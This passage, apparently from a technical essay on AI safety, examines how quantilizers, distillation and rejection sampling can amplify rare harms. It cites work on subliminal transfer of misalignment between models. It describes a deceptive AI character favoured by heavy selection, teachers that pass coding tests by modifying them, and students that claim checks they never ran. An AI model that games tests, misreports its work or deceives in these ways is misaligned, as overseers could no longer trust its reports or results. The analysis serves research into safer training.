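*Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Adam Jermyn, 2022) describes another way a base built on internet text can fail. Jermyn imagined prompting a language model to write as a good person explaining how they intend to accomplish a task. The quantilizer draws 1/*q* responses and returns the best. With a single draw, it is about as safe and capable as a random good person, although the model may portray someone who only believes they are good.

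With more draws, the best response tends to come from a more capable character. That character might be a brilliant biologist having the best insight of their life or, with enough draws, a deceptive AI pretending to be a brilliant and good biologist. The deceptive AI would be very rare in the base, but selection will favor it if it outperforms every human character.

Suppose that one response in 100,000 comes from a deceptive AI character and always ranks at the top. By the *w*/*q* formula, the quantilizer returns such a response 0.1% of the time at *q* = 1%, 10% of the time at *q* = 0.01%, and every time at *q* = 0.001%. Nobody has measured the real share, so the argument is more a reason to avoid extreme selection than to expect disaster at *q* = 1%.

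Jermyn also thought the method was a poor use of compute. Getting one response from the top thousandth takes about 1,000 draws, and he expected developers to gain more by training bigger models for longer.

One commenter replied that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than other kinds of optimizers when the training data are safe and mild selection is enough, not to make language models safer. The commenter worried less about the effect of selection than about training data that are unsafe to begin with. A second commenter proposed training the model repeatedly on its own outputs, so that its standard for fairly good biology would gradually rise and nobody would need to ask for a superhuman biologist. Jermyn preferred this to asking directly, but thought a gradual path could still lead from an ordinary person to a dangerous model.

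Later experiments make the characters less speculative. Vetter and colleagues artificially strengthened one feature in Google's Gemma 3 27B, and the model gave misaligned answers 62% of the time, speaking as an assistant that called itself harmful. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added synthetic documents about AI to the pretraining data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. Documents about misaligned AI increased misaligned behavior, while documents about aligned AI reduced it from 45% to 9%. Later fine-tuning weakened these effects but did not remove them.

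What people write about AI therefore probably influences how a model plays an AI character. But neither experiment measured how often a deceptive character appears unprompted, or gave such a character the abilities it would need to outrank a competent human biologist.

### Many authors, writing for their own reasons

Internet authors have some advantages over hired labelers. About 40 people wrote most of InstructGPT's demonstrations under one set of instructions. A large forum has far more contributors, and no single employer instructed or screened them all. People with different training and habits also answer the same question, which gives a quantilizer the range of human alternatives it needs. LIMA kept only the top answer to each question, but a developer who wanted a base for a quantilizer could keep every answer.

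Older text was also written before there was any training target to write for. Someone who explained in 2012 how to fix a bicycle was trying to help another cyclist, and had no reason to wonder what a language model would learn from the answer. They weren't writing replies for an imaginary assistant or trying to keep up a productivity score. Many such writers had an incentive, since they wanted votes, but they had no motive to deceive a developer.

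Newer text is less trustworthy because models write some of it and some people publish pages meant to spoil training data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines tools for this purpose, including Nepenthes, which leads web crawlers into a maze of worthless pages. A search of more than 443 million FineWeb documents found only one page from such a maze, but the filters tested did not separate this kind of material from sound text of the same type. A developer could use only text archived before chatbots became common, but it would lack what people have learned since.

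### Writing about an act and doing it

A more basic difficulty is that most text doesn't record what its author did. A novelist can describe a poisoning without having poisoned anyone, and a man who boasts online about hacking his employer may have made it up. Of LIMA's 1,000 demonstrations, 150 were creative writing. Several of the features that Wang and colleagues found most effective at making GPT-4o misbehave were most active on fiction and sarcasm, which decent people may have written.

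The frequency of a harm in text can therefore differ greatly from its frequency in life. A bookkeeper who keeps honest accounts for thirty years leaves almost no trace online, while one who embezzles may prompt news reports, court records and a television series. A model trained on this text could give embezzlement a much higher probability than its actual rate among bookkeepers. It could also give too low a probability to harms that people hide or fail to notice, such as padded expense claims.

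The original case for a human base relied on how rarely people commit certain acts when they have the chance. Counting sentences about those acts can't replace that evidence, and even a perfect model of internet text would reproduce only what people write.

As with labelers' demonstrations, the gap is much smaller when the text is the work itself. Others can run a function that a programmer posts on Stack Exchange and report what went wrong, so the site is a reasonable source for a base that writes short programs. But it is a poor source for an agent that manages a company's accounts, because people with access to such accounts seldom publish a full record of what they did with that access.

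## Does trust pass from a teacher model to a student trained on its outputs?

Collecting demonstrations from people is expensive, so many developers have a model write them instead. A student trained this way may be trained on no human demonstrations, so any trust in it as a base distribution has to come through its teacher. The argument for that trust is that if the teacher imitates trustworthy people and the student imitates the teacher, then the student imitates those people too.

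### How imitation gaps add up

The argument holds for total variation distance, but the gaps add. Write P for the people, T for the teacher and S for the student. For any event, the difference between the people's probability and the student's is at most the difference between people and teacher plus the difference between teacher and student. So

TV(P, S) ≤ TV(P, T) + TV(T, S).

If a developer trains five models in turn, the first within 0.001 of the people and each later one within 0.001 of the model before it, the fifth can be 0.005 away from the people. By the imitation-gap bound, the gaps alone can add as much as 0.5 to the expected hidden cost of a quantilizer that uses the fifth model with *q* = 0.01, if no action has a cost above 1.

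Relative errors grow faster because they multiply. Suppose people do some harm once in 100,000 times, and each model is at most twice as likely to do it as its teacher. The fifth model can then be up to 32 times as likely to do the harm as people are. The table gives the upper limit on the chance that a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does the harm.

| Models in the chain | If each step adds a gap of 0.001 | If each step at most doubles the harm |
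|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 20% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 50% | 3.2% |
| 10 | No protection | No protection |

These limits assume that every model's mistakes push in the same harmful direction. Some mistakes will probably cancel out, though models with the same design and training method may make the same ones.

Distillation has an advantage over imitating people directly because both models assign an explicit probability to any response. A developer can therefore calculate how much more likely the student is than the teacher to give a particular harmful response. The developer can also ask the teacher the same question a thousand times, which few people would agree to. Distillation doesn't make it any easier to measure how much the teacher differs from the people it imitates.

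### When the teacher does not imitate people

The argument fails if the teacher doesn't behave much like any trustworthy person, and reinforcement learning can easily produce such a teacher. A student that copied the boat-racing agent perfectly would be at zero distance from its teacher and would also drive in circles. Similarly, if a teacher has learned to pass programming tests by modifying them, a student that imitates it more closely will cheat more often.

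The KL penalty that developers commonly use in reinforcement learning can be very weak. The AllSpark Team's *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) describes training with a penalty coefficient of 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1. In theory, the optimal policy under such a penalty multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(reward/0.001), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If one response's reward is 0.01 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Actual training usually stops well short of this optimum, but the penalty alone does little to keep the model close to where it began.

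Developers also have a practical reason to choose teachers that have moved away from plain imitation. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on a family of small models, found that a student still in pretraining became stronger when its teacher had been through post-training than when its teacher had only been pretrained.

A developer who wants to keep the inheritance argument could use an SFT checkpoint trained on human-written demonstrations as the teacher. The student would then be two imitation gaps away from the people who wrote them.

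### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

A developer who reads every demonstration can still miss something the student will learn from the demonstrations. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subliminal Learning* that models can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to those traits.

In the main experiment, the researchers gave a model a system prompt, an instruction that precedes the conversation, telling it to love owls. This teacher then continued lists of numbers. The researchers discarded any answer that didn't match a strict format of numbers and separators. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt, and asked it questions such as what its favorite animal was.

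According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named their teacher's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or math reasoning, and when the researchers gave the teacher its preference by fine-tuning instead of prompting.

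A more worrying version used misaligned teachers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from one teacher's lists, but a student trained on the remaining numbers still produced harmful answers. In another test, a misaligned teacher wrote out its reasoning on math problems, and the researchers kept only correct answers whose reasoning showed no sign of misalignment. The student trained on these answers still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

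Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filters might have missed traces of the traits in the data. They asked language models to classify the data, put examples into a model's prompt to see whether the trait would appear, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the traits.

A student model can learn things about its teacher that aren't visible in the teacher's outputs, which weakens the case for checking a base distribution by reading its demonstrations. Clean demonstrations by people limit the harm rate of the people who wrote them, but clean demonstrations by a model may not limit the student's harm rate in the same way.

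Subliminal learning could also help the inheritance argument. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) observes that the traits passed this way may be benign. If a teacher had the habits of honest people, a student might acquire more of that honesty than the demonstrations show. But to rely on this, the developer would already need to know the teacher's traits, including those it shows only outside tests.

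### Why the starting model matters

Number lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano changed students based on the same model but not students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and Cloud and colleagues thought this was likely because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

They also proved a theorem that helps explain this pattern. A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows:

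1. The student starts with weights *θ*, and the teacher has weights *θ* + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave it the trait.
2. Let the matrix J describe how the model's outputs for some input respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ.
3. One small step of training to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by *η*JᵀJΔ, where *η* is the size of the step.
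4. The inner product of this change with Δ is *η*‖JΔ‖², which is never negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input was.

If the two models start from different weights, the difference in their outputs no longer takes the form JΔ, so the argument doesn't apply. The theorem covers only one small step and doesn't establish that a student will pick up any particular trait. But Cloud and colleagues demonstrated a strong form of the effect in a small image-recognition network. A student learned to classify handwritten digits although its training included no images of digits and none of the teacher's outputs for them.

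Nature published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to the 2025 summary, teacher and student must share a base model. The Nature version extends this to base models that are "behaviourally matched", and recommends that safety evaluations examine the origins of models and training data as well as behavior.

### Is the effect an artifact?

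Several groups tried to reproduce the effect in 2026, with mixed results. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a popular shortcut in fine-tuning. LoRA leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additions to them. A setting called the rank determines how complex those additions can be.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, the effect rose and then fell as the rank increased. The model named cats 9.5% of the time before training. After training on numbers from a teacher model that favored cats, it named them 39% of the time at rank 8 but only 1.4% at rank 128. For eagles, the rate peaked at 71.9% at rank 128 and fell to 6.5% at rank 512. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, produced no effect.

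The effect also depended on the system prompt. A model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves named wolves 50.4% of the time when the test used the same system prompt as the training. Without a system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the 8.9% before training.

These results show that the effect is fragile, but "artifact" is probably too strong. Nief and colleagues used a single learning rate and 10,000 examples for all ranks, which may have suited some ranks better than others. They also couldn't examine OpenAI's fine-tuning service, where the original effect had been most consistent. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found that preferences did pass under full fine-tuning in a much smaller model.

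van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, could not repeat the GPT-4.1 experiments because that fine-tuning service is no longer available. They confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and tried it with new traits. In one case, students of an ordinary teacher mentioned Donald Trump in about 0.06% of their answers about politicians, and students of a Trump-loving teacher mentioned him in about 78%. On the other hand, some animals became less popular with students whose teachers loved them, and Ministral 8B, a model from the French company Mistral, showed almost no effect for any trait.

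Findings for Llama 3.1 8B conflict. Nief and colleagues saw almost no effect, while Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, found that students named the target animal almost every time. A failed attempt to pass on a trait is therefore weak evidence that the model can't acquire traits this way.

### How numbers can carry a preference

Hadley and Gultepe concluded that accidental connections in a model's weights play a crucial role in passing a preference from teacher to student through numbers. Telling a model to love cats slightly shifts the numbers it writes, even without a meaningful link between those numbers and cats, and training on them can pass the preference to a student with the same accidental connections. Another possible explanation is that meaningful associations carry the preference. For example, a cat-loving model might write more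 nines because people say that cats have nine lives. To test this, Hadley and Gultepe added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If meaningful associations carried the preference, the noise should have weakened the effect. Instead, the effect became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a system prompt making a teacher favor an animal had much the same effect as adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern that researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. Training on the teacher's numbers gave the student a similar vector. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

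This account helps predict which traits a student will pick up. Adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs directly to a model didn't make it prefer those animals, and students didn't learn those preferences from numbers either. A developer could use a similar test to find out which unwanted traits a teacher is most likely to pass on, but would have to think of the traits first.

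### Transfer between different models

Tang and colleagues tested how much of the starting model a teacher and student must share for a trait to pass between them. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, including 160-million-parameter versions that differ only in starting weights or the order of training data. Each teacher had a preference for a particular animal and generated lists of numbers. They trained students on these lists with many different settings and counted a run as a clear success if the student gave the animal a higher probability than any control student did.

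| Teacher and student | Clear successes | Median increase in those runs | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points | 98.9 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points | 85.7 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points | 29.2 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points | 61.1 points |
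| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points | 44.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points | 18.9 points |

Shared starting weights are therefore not necessary, but they make a large difference. The strongest results between different Pythia models often required so much training that the student became worse at ordinary language. The contrast was smaller in OLMo models with a billion parameters, where the median increase was 9.6 points when the teacher and student were the same model and 2.5 points when both the starting weights and the training text differed.

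An increase of 0.8 percentage points would hardly matter if it only affected which animals a chatbot prefers. But if it consisted of harmful responses with top scores, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would choose one of them 80% of the time.

Tang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities that the teacher gives to each possible next token. A preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models, and models with the same starting point had no consistent advantage. The preference passed partly because the teacher gives the word "bear" an unusually high probability, which the student can learn from even if the text never mentions bears. When the researchers hid the probabilities of animal names, the effect dropped sharply, and it almost disappeared when the 160-million-parameter model was the teacher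 and a 410-million-parameter model was the student.

### When a teacher loses its safety training

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) studied a trait more relevant to dangerous behavior than favorite animals, the tendency to refuse harmful requests. They weakened this tendency in two teachers by adjusting the internal pattern associated with refusal by varying amounts. The teachers then answered up to 1,000 harmless prompts, and students with the same starting weights trained on the answers. GPT-4.1 judged how many of 100 harmful requests received an unsafe response.

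| Model and adjustment | Teacher's unsafe responses | Student's unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 4% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, medium | 59% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, strongest | 92% | 60% |
| Llama-2-7B, none | 1% | 2% |
| Llama-2-7B, medium | 45% | 5% |
| Llama-2-7B, strongest | 97% | 33% |

The strongest adjustment raised the Qwen teacher's rate by 88 points and its student's by 54, so 61% of the increase passed to the student. The share was 32% for Llama, although 19% of that teacher's outputs had become degenerate. The Llama student stayed safe until its teacher was badly compromised, while the Qwen student's safety declined steadily.

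This test is closer to ordinary distillation than the number lists are, but its results are harder to interpret. A teacher that no longer refuses may answer harmless questions in a noticeably different tone, and the student could learn from that. König and colleagues also recommend repeating the experiment with a random adjustment, to check that the damage comes specifically from weakening refusal.

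They leave open whether the damage builds up when students become teachers. In a simple calculation where each student takes on 61% of its teacher's extra unsafe behavior and nothing else goes wrong, only about 8% of the original damage would remain after five rounds. If each model also picked up a small amount of new damage, *u*, from its own reinforcement learning before teaching the next one, the total would approach *u*/(1 − 0.61), or about 2.6 times the damage from a single round. Even this would be less severe than the worst case for imitation gaps, where the gaps from earlier rounds don't fade at all.

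### What this means for ordinary distillation

The risk is greatest when the teacher and student start from the same weights. This happens, for example, when a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model, uses the result to write demonstrations, and then fine-tunes the original pretrained model on them. Preferences can also pass through more ordinary data than lists of numbers. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences passed from teacher to student in eight further tasks, though unevenly. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales passed almost every time and a preference for giraffes never did.

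Using a teacher from another model family should greatly reduce the effect when the student learns only from sampled text, but may not remove it. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes passing positive feelings about Catholicism, New York City and Stalin between model families through normal-looking text. Ordinary prose has more room for tone and emphasis than a list of numbers, so the student may be picking up on meaning that readers overlook.

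Developers can also change how they train the student. In *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) penalized KL divergence during fine-tuning. The penalty greatly reduced the traits that students acquired while preserving most of their improvement at the task, and it worked better early in training than late. The traits sometimes appeared briefly during training and then vanished, so testing only the finished model can miss them.

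### Human authors have no shared weights

Text written by people has an advantage over text written by a model, because a human author shares no starting weights with the model being trained, so the theorem about shared weights doesn't apply. People also don't have the same accidental associations between animals and numbers. If a bookkeeper who loves owls writes out invoice totals, no known mechanism would pass that preference to a model trained on them.

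Human authors reveal their attitudes in what they write and how, and another person has at least some chance of noticing a sarcastic tone or a missing safety warning. So a careful reading of human demonstrations is better evidence about what a model will learn from them than an equally careful reading of a model's demonstrations.

This is an inference, because none of the experiments above used human authors. There is also some room for doubt, because traits occasionally passed between models from different families, which don't share weights. But those cases involved two language models, which are likely to have much more in common with each other than either has with a person.

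### The same questions with different teachers

A teacher also influences its student in ways that are easy to see. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, compared four teachers on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. To make the comparison fair, they used only the roughly 8,100 tasks that all four had solved. They trained identical students on each teacher's solutions, then tested them on a separate benchmark.

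| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Average turns per solution | Score of a student with 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 20.6% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest teacher, but its student was the weakest. Yang and colleagues think this is because DeepSeek-V3.2 more often looked at a file or folder before changing it, while Claude tended to go straight to the solution. When they excluded DeepSeek's checking steps from the training, its student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%. Training on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed attempts even produced a slightly better student than training on Claude's 8,100 successes.

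All 8,100 demonstrations from each teacher had passed the same tests, so a developer who looked only at the results would have considered the four sets equally good, but students learned different habits from them. The habit of checking a file before changing it also matters for safety because an agent that skips this step is more likely to delete something by mistake.

### Style passes more easily than ability

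In 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* warned that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident style but much less of its factual accuracy. Later work supports part of this warning. In *Learning to Learn from Context*, researchers took a student model that scored 13.7% on a test of reasoning about long documents and trained copies of it on the same questions, with answers from three different teachers. The lengths are medians, in tokens.

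| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student's score | Teacher's reasoning length | Student's reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 20.9% | 19.8% | 2,821 | 2,936 |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 23.9% | 22.8% | 7,850 | 7,626 |
| Kimi-K3 | 27.0% | 19.7% | 3,764 | 4,109 |

Each student reasoned for about as long as its teacher, but Kimi-K3's student scored far lower than Kimi-K3. Kimi-K3 could find the right answer with relatively little reasoning, and its student learned to reason about as briefly but not as well. In one task, the model had to play a grumpy neighbor who refuses to answer personal questions. Kimi-K3 managed this, but its student reasoned for only 155 tokens and overlooked that rule.

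Ability does sometimes pass from teacher to student. All three students in the table improved a great deal. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) reports that, of three teachers answering the same prompts, the strongest produced the best student. In *Ministral 3*, a stronger teacher helped in post-training but not in pretraining. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (2026) compares 30 teachers and six student models and concludes that the best teacher depends on the student, even when every answer is correct.

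A student that has its teacher's style but not its ability is a risky base distribution for a quantilizer. Suppose a teacher writes "I have checked the totals" only after checking them. A student could learn to write the sentence without learning to do the check, so the sentence would no longer be good evidence that the totals were checked. A proxy score that rewards careful-sounding work would then favor false reports.

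Later training can also hide a teacher's influence. After reinforcement learning, the students of GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-2.4T scored almost the same on the long-document test (24.5% and 24.6%), but they scored 9.1% and 13.8% on a companion test that the training hadn't targeted.

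## What changes when demonstrations are selected by a score before training?

The 1/*q* bound limits how far a quantilizer can depart from its base distribution. It doesn't cover any earlier selection, when developers decided which demonstrations to train on. In rejection sampling, a common method, a model writes several responses to each prompt, and developers keep the highest-scoring one and fine-tune a model on the selected responses. The score may come from an automatic check or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

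The fine-tuned model imitates the results of best-of-*n* sampling. A developer who uses this SFT checkpoint as a base distribution is therefore sampling from a distribution already shaped by selection, and then selecting again.

### Rejection sampling in practice

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that many details of the method, such as which prompts to use and how to choose a reward model, are poorly documented. Meta has published more than most developers. *Llama 2* (2023) describes five successive versions of a chat model and reports that Meta used rejection sampling alone until the fourth. In each round, the latest model answered every prompt several times, the best available reward model scored the answers, and the highest-scoring answer became the training target. The paper does not state how many answers Meta drew per prompt, but it plots the possible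 gain for up to 100.

The third version trained only on samples from the second and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds, which largely fixed the problem.

For Llama 3, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers per prompt and ran six rounds of training, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Each round also included direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

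Newer recipes often draw the samples from a model that has already been trained with reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of the 800,000 fine-tuning examples described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) came from rejection sampling on such a model. The recipe in *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), for a model that acts in the physical world, draws four answers to each question from a model trained with reinforcement learning, then trains a fresh copy of the pretrained model on the answers it keeps. The selection still affects the fresh copy, because it learns to imitate the selected answers.

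### How the factors multiply

One round of best-of-*n* makes no response more than *n* times as likely as before. Suppose a developer runs *k* rounds, sampling from the latest model each time, and each new model learns the distribution of the picks exactly. If D₀ is the starting model, a quantilizer built on the final model satisfies

Q(*a*) ≤ (*n*ᵏ / *q*) D₀(*a*).

With *n* = 10, *k* = 3 and *q* = 0.1, the factor is 10 × 10 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. The table shows the limits for a harm that the starting model causes one time in a million.

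| Rounds of best-of-10 | Limit in the final model | Limit after quantilizing at *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1% |
| 4 | 1% | 10% |
| 6 | No protection | No protection |

A harm can come very close to these limits if it has the highest score in every round. The best of ten responses, each of which was the best of ten, is the best of 100. Three exact rounds with the same score therefore equal best-of-1,000 from the starting model, and six equal best-of-1,000,000. After six rounds, the one-in-a-million harm would make up about 63% of the model's responses.

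Three rounds is a realistic number. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes an AI agent assigned to improve small language models. On a set of school math problems, the agent ran three rounds of rejection sampling and fed the results into successive stages of fine-tuning.

Real models don't learn each distribution exactly, and later rounds can amplify their mistakes. If the first new model gives a top-scoring harmful response a probability of 0.1%, two more rounds of best-of-10 can raise this to nearly 10%. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would then choose the harmful response almost every time, even if the starting model never produced it.

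The formula also applies only if nothing but rejection sampling changes the model. Reinforcement learning and DPO, as developers usually run them, don't put a useful cap on how much more probable each response can become. So for the Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1 recipes, the formula can't connect the final model to the people who wrote the original demonstrations.

### Where repeated selection leads

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if the rounds of selection and training continue indefinitely. Their motivating example was image generators such as Midjourney, which shows users four pictures and lets them pick one to enlarge. The enlarged pictures end up in datasets that developers use to train new models.

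In this setting, a model produces *n* candidates and a person picks one with probability proportional to e^*r*, where *r* is the candidate's reward. A candidate whose reward is 1 point higher than another's is therefore about 2.7 times as likely to be picked. The next model trains only on the picks.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of e^*r* rises in every round unless all the outputs already have the same reward. If some share of the starting model's outputs has the highest possible reward, the process converges to a model that produces only those outputs, in the same proportions to each other as in the starting model.

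At this limit, all outputs have the same score, so a quantilizer that uses that score has no further effect. Even with *q* = 1, it behaves like a maximizer over what the starting model could produce. If one in 1,000 of the starting model's top-scoring outputs was harmful, one in 1,000 of all the final model's outputs is harmful. If the only output with the top score was harmful, the final model always produces it.

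In an experiment with small photographs, the researchers generated 50,000 images in each round and kept 2,500. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an airplane, the model was producing almost only airplanes within ten rounds. They then rewarded confidence in any of the ten categories. This score did not explicitly favor any category, but the category proportions became more and more uneven as the reward rose.

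### Mixing in reference data

Developers can limit the drift by including data from a fixed reference distribution, such as human-written text, in every round. Let *m* be the share of the training data that comes from picks, and suppose that the current model makes no output more than B times as likely as the reference does. In the next round, the reference data contribute 1 − *m* and the picks contribute at most *mn*B. The cap stays the same if

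(1 − *m*) + *mn*B = B, so B = (1 − *m*) / (1 − *mn*).

This only works if *m* is less than 1/*n*. It is a rearranged version of a step in the proof by Ferbach and colleagues, who used it to limit the KL divergence from the reference. With *n* = 10:

| Share of picks in the training data | Cap after 3 rounds | Cap after any number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 9% | 3.2 | 9.1 |
| 50% | 141 | None |
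| 100% | 1,000 | None |

At 5%, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 makes no response more than 19 times as likely as it is in the reference data, however long the process continues. At 50%, a harmful response that always gets the top score grows to about half of the model's responses, however rare it was at the start, because nearly every pick is eventually harmful.

Rejection-sampled answers made up 18.8% of Llama 3's multilingual fine-tuning data, above the 10% threshold for ten samples per prompt. If the rest had come from a fixed reference, the cap after six rounds would be about 84 with ten samples per prompt and 38,000 with 30. Much of the rest was also synthetic, so these figures are only illustrations.

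In *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025) extended the analysis to people with different tastes who don't always choose consistently, and found the same threshold. When picks make up less than 1/*n* of the data, the process has a single limit, and small changes to the rewards change the results only slightly. Without reference data, a tiny change can reverse the outcome. For example, two outputs tied for the highest reward both survive, but if one gains the slightest advantage, it eventually replaces the other.

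### If the judges change or disagree

These results assume that people's preferences stay the same. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies preferences that drift toward whatever the model produces. When the model trains only on outputs people pick, an output with a large enough early lead takes over, and people come to prefer it. With enough reference data, the system reaches the same final state wherever it started. A similar takeover could happen when developers collect new human ratings in each round, as Meta did, if raters get used to a model's recurring flaws.

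*When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies two models that train on each other's outputs. More human selection improves the match with people's preferences when there is only one model, but can worsen it when there are two, because the effect on one model feeds back to it through the other.

Reference data also give limited protection against people who select data in bad faith. In image experiments, *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that adding a limited amount of real data did not stop malicious selection from misaligning the model.

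### Can selection make a base safer?

The 1% in the three-round example is a worst case, because it requires the harmful response to outrank every alternative in all three rounds, and most harmful responses won't. If harmful responses score lower, selection makes them rarer. Suppose 10% of a model's responses are harmful and these always rank last. Best-of-10 then returns a harmful response only if all ten are harmful, which has a one in ten billion chance of happening.

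Selection can also remove mistakes that a model has added to its demonstrators' behavior. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) trained the language model GLM-4.6 on 1,181 records of its own work. Its average benchmark score was 0.205 after training on unfiltered records and 0.421 after training on the same number of filtered ones, which was better than before training. Unfiltered imitation of a model is therefore not obviously safer. But these benchmarks measured ability, and a rare harm could have become more common without changing the scores.

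How much safety improves depends on which unsafe responses the score misses. In a later stage of training Llama 2, Meta used a safety score with a threshold that caught 55% of the unsafe responses in a test set. If 1% of a model's responses are unsafe, a filter with that catch rate would reduce the share to about 0.45%. Filtering again with the same scorer wouldn't help much, because it would probably miss the same kinds of response. If the missed responses also seem more helpful than safe ones, selecting for helpfulness will make them more common.

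If one answer in a million is harmful, a developer who draws ten answers to each of 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of drawing a harmful one. But if one is drawn and scores highest for its prompt, it becomes one of 10,000 demonstrations, which is 100 times its original share.

### Tests and learned reward models

An automatic check, such as running a program against unit tests, usually gives a pass or a fail. Discarding the failures makes each passing response 1/*s* times as likely, where *s* is the share that passes. In *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about weather data, 31.7% of a small model's attempts and 55.0% of a larger model's met the main requirements. These overall rates correspond to factors of about 3.2 and 1.8, well below the maximum of 10 for best-of-10. But on a question that a model gets right only 1% of the time, the factor is 100.

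If a model has learned the distribution of passing responses exactly, repeating the same pass/fail check selects no further, because everything the model produces already passes. When a reward model scores the responses instead, one nearly always scores highest, so selection continues in every round.

Many pipelines that check responses also rank the ones that pass. The Zephyrus-R1 researchers kept at most two successful attempts per question, preferring those with fewer errors, fewer turns and shorter responses. Preferring fewer turns could remove the habit of looking at a file before changing it, which made DeepSeek-V3.2 such a good teacher.

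Passing a test is good evidence only if the test is sound, and even a sound test can miss a security flaw. For some of the Llama 3 data, the model wrote the unit tests for its own programs, and when a program failed, the model could change either the program or the tests.

Reward models are less reliable when the candidates are similar. Llama 2's safety reward model matched human raters' preferences 94.3% of the time when one response was significantly better, but only 55.3% of the time when the difference was negligible or the raters were unsure. Random errors like these mostly make selection weaker. Consistent errors, such as a preference for confident wording, are more dangerous because they bias selection in the same direction every round.

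Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took this into account in *Rufus-Air* when they ordered the stages of reinforcement learning for an Amazon model. They generally put rewards that are hard to exploit, such as math and coding checks, first and the judge of open-ended answers last, so that training would spend less time exploiting the judge's errors. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports more encouraging results for imperfect judges, finding that inexpensive ones can train models well, but it did not include a dedicated test of whether models learned to exploit the judges' biases.

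A developer who quantilizes a checkpoint trained on demonstrations selected by score should avoid ranking its outputs with the same score. An error in that score has already made some bad responses more common, and the quantilizer would favor them again. A different score helps only to the extent that its errors differ.

### Human demonstrations are filtered too

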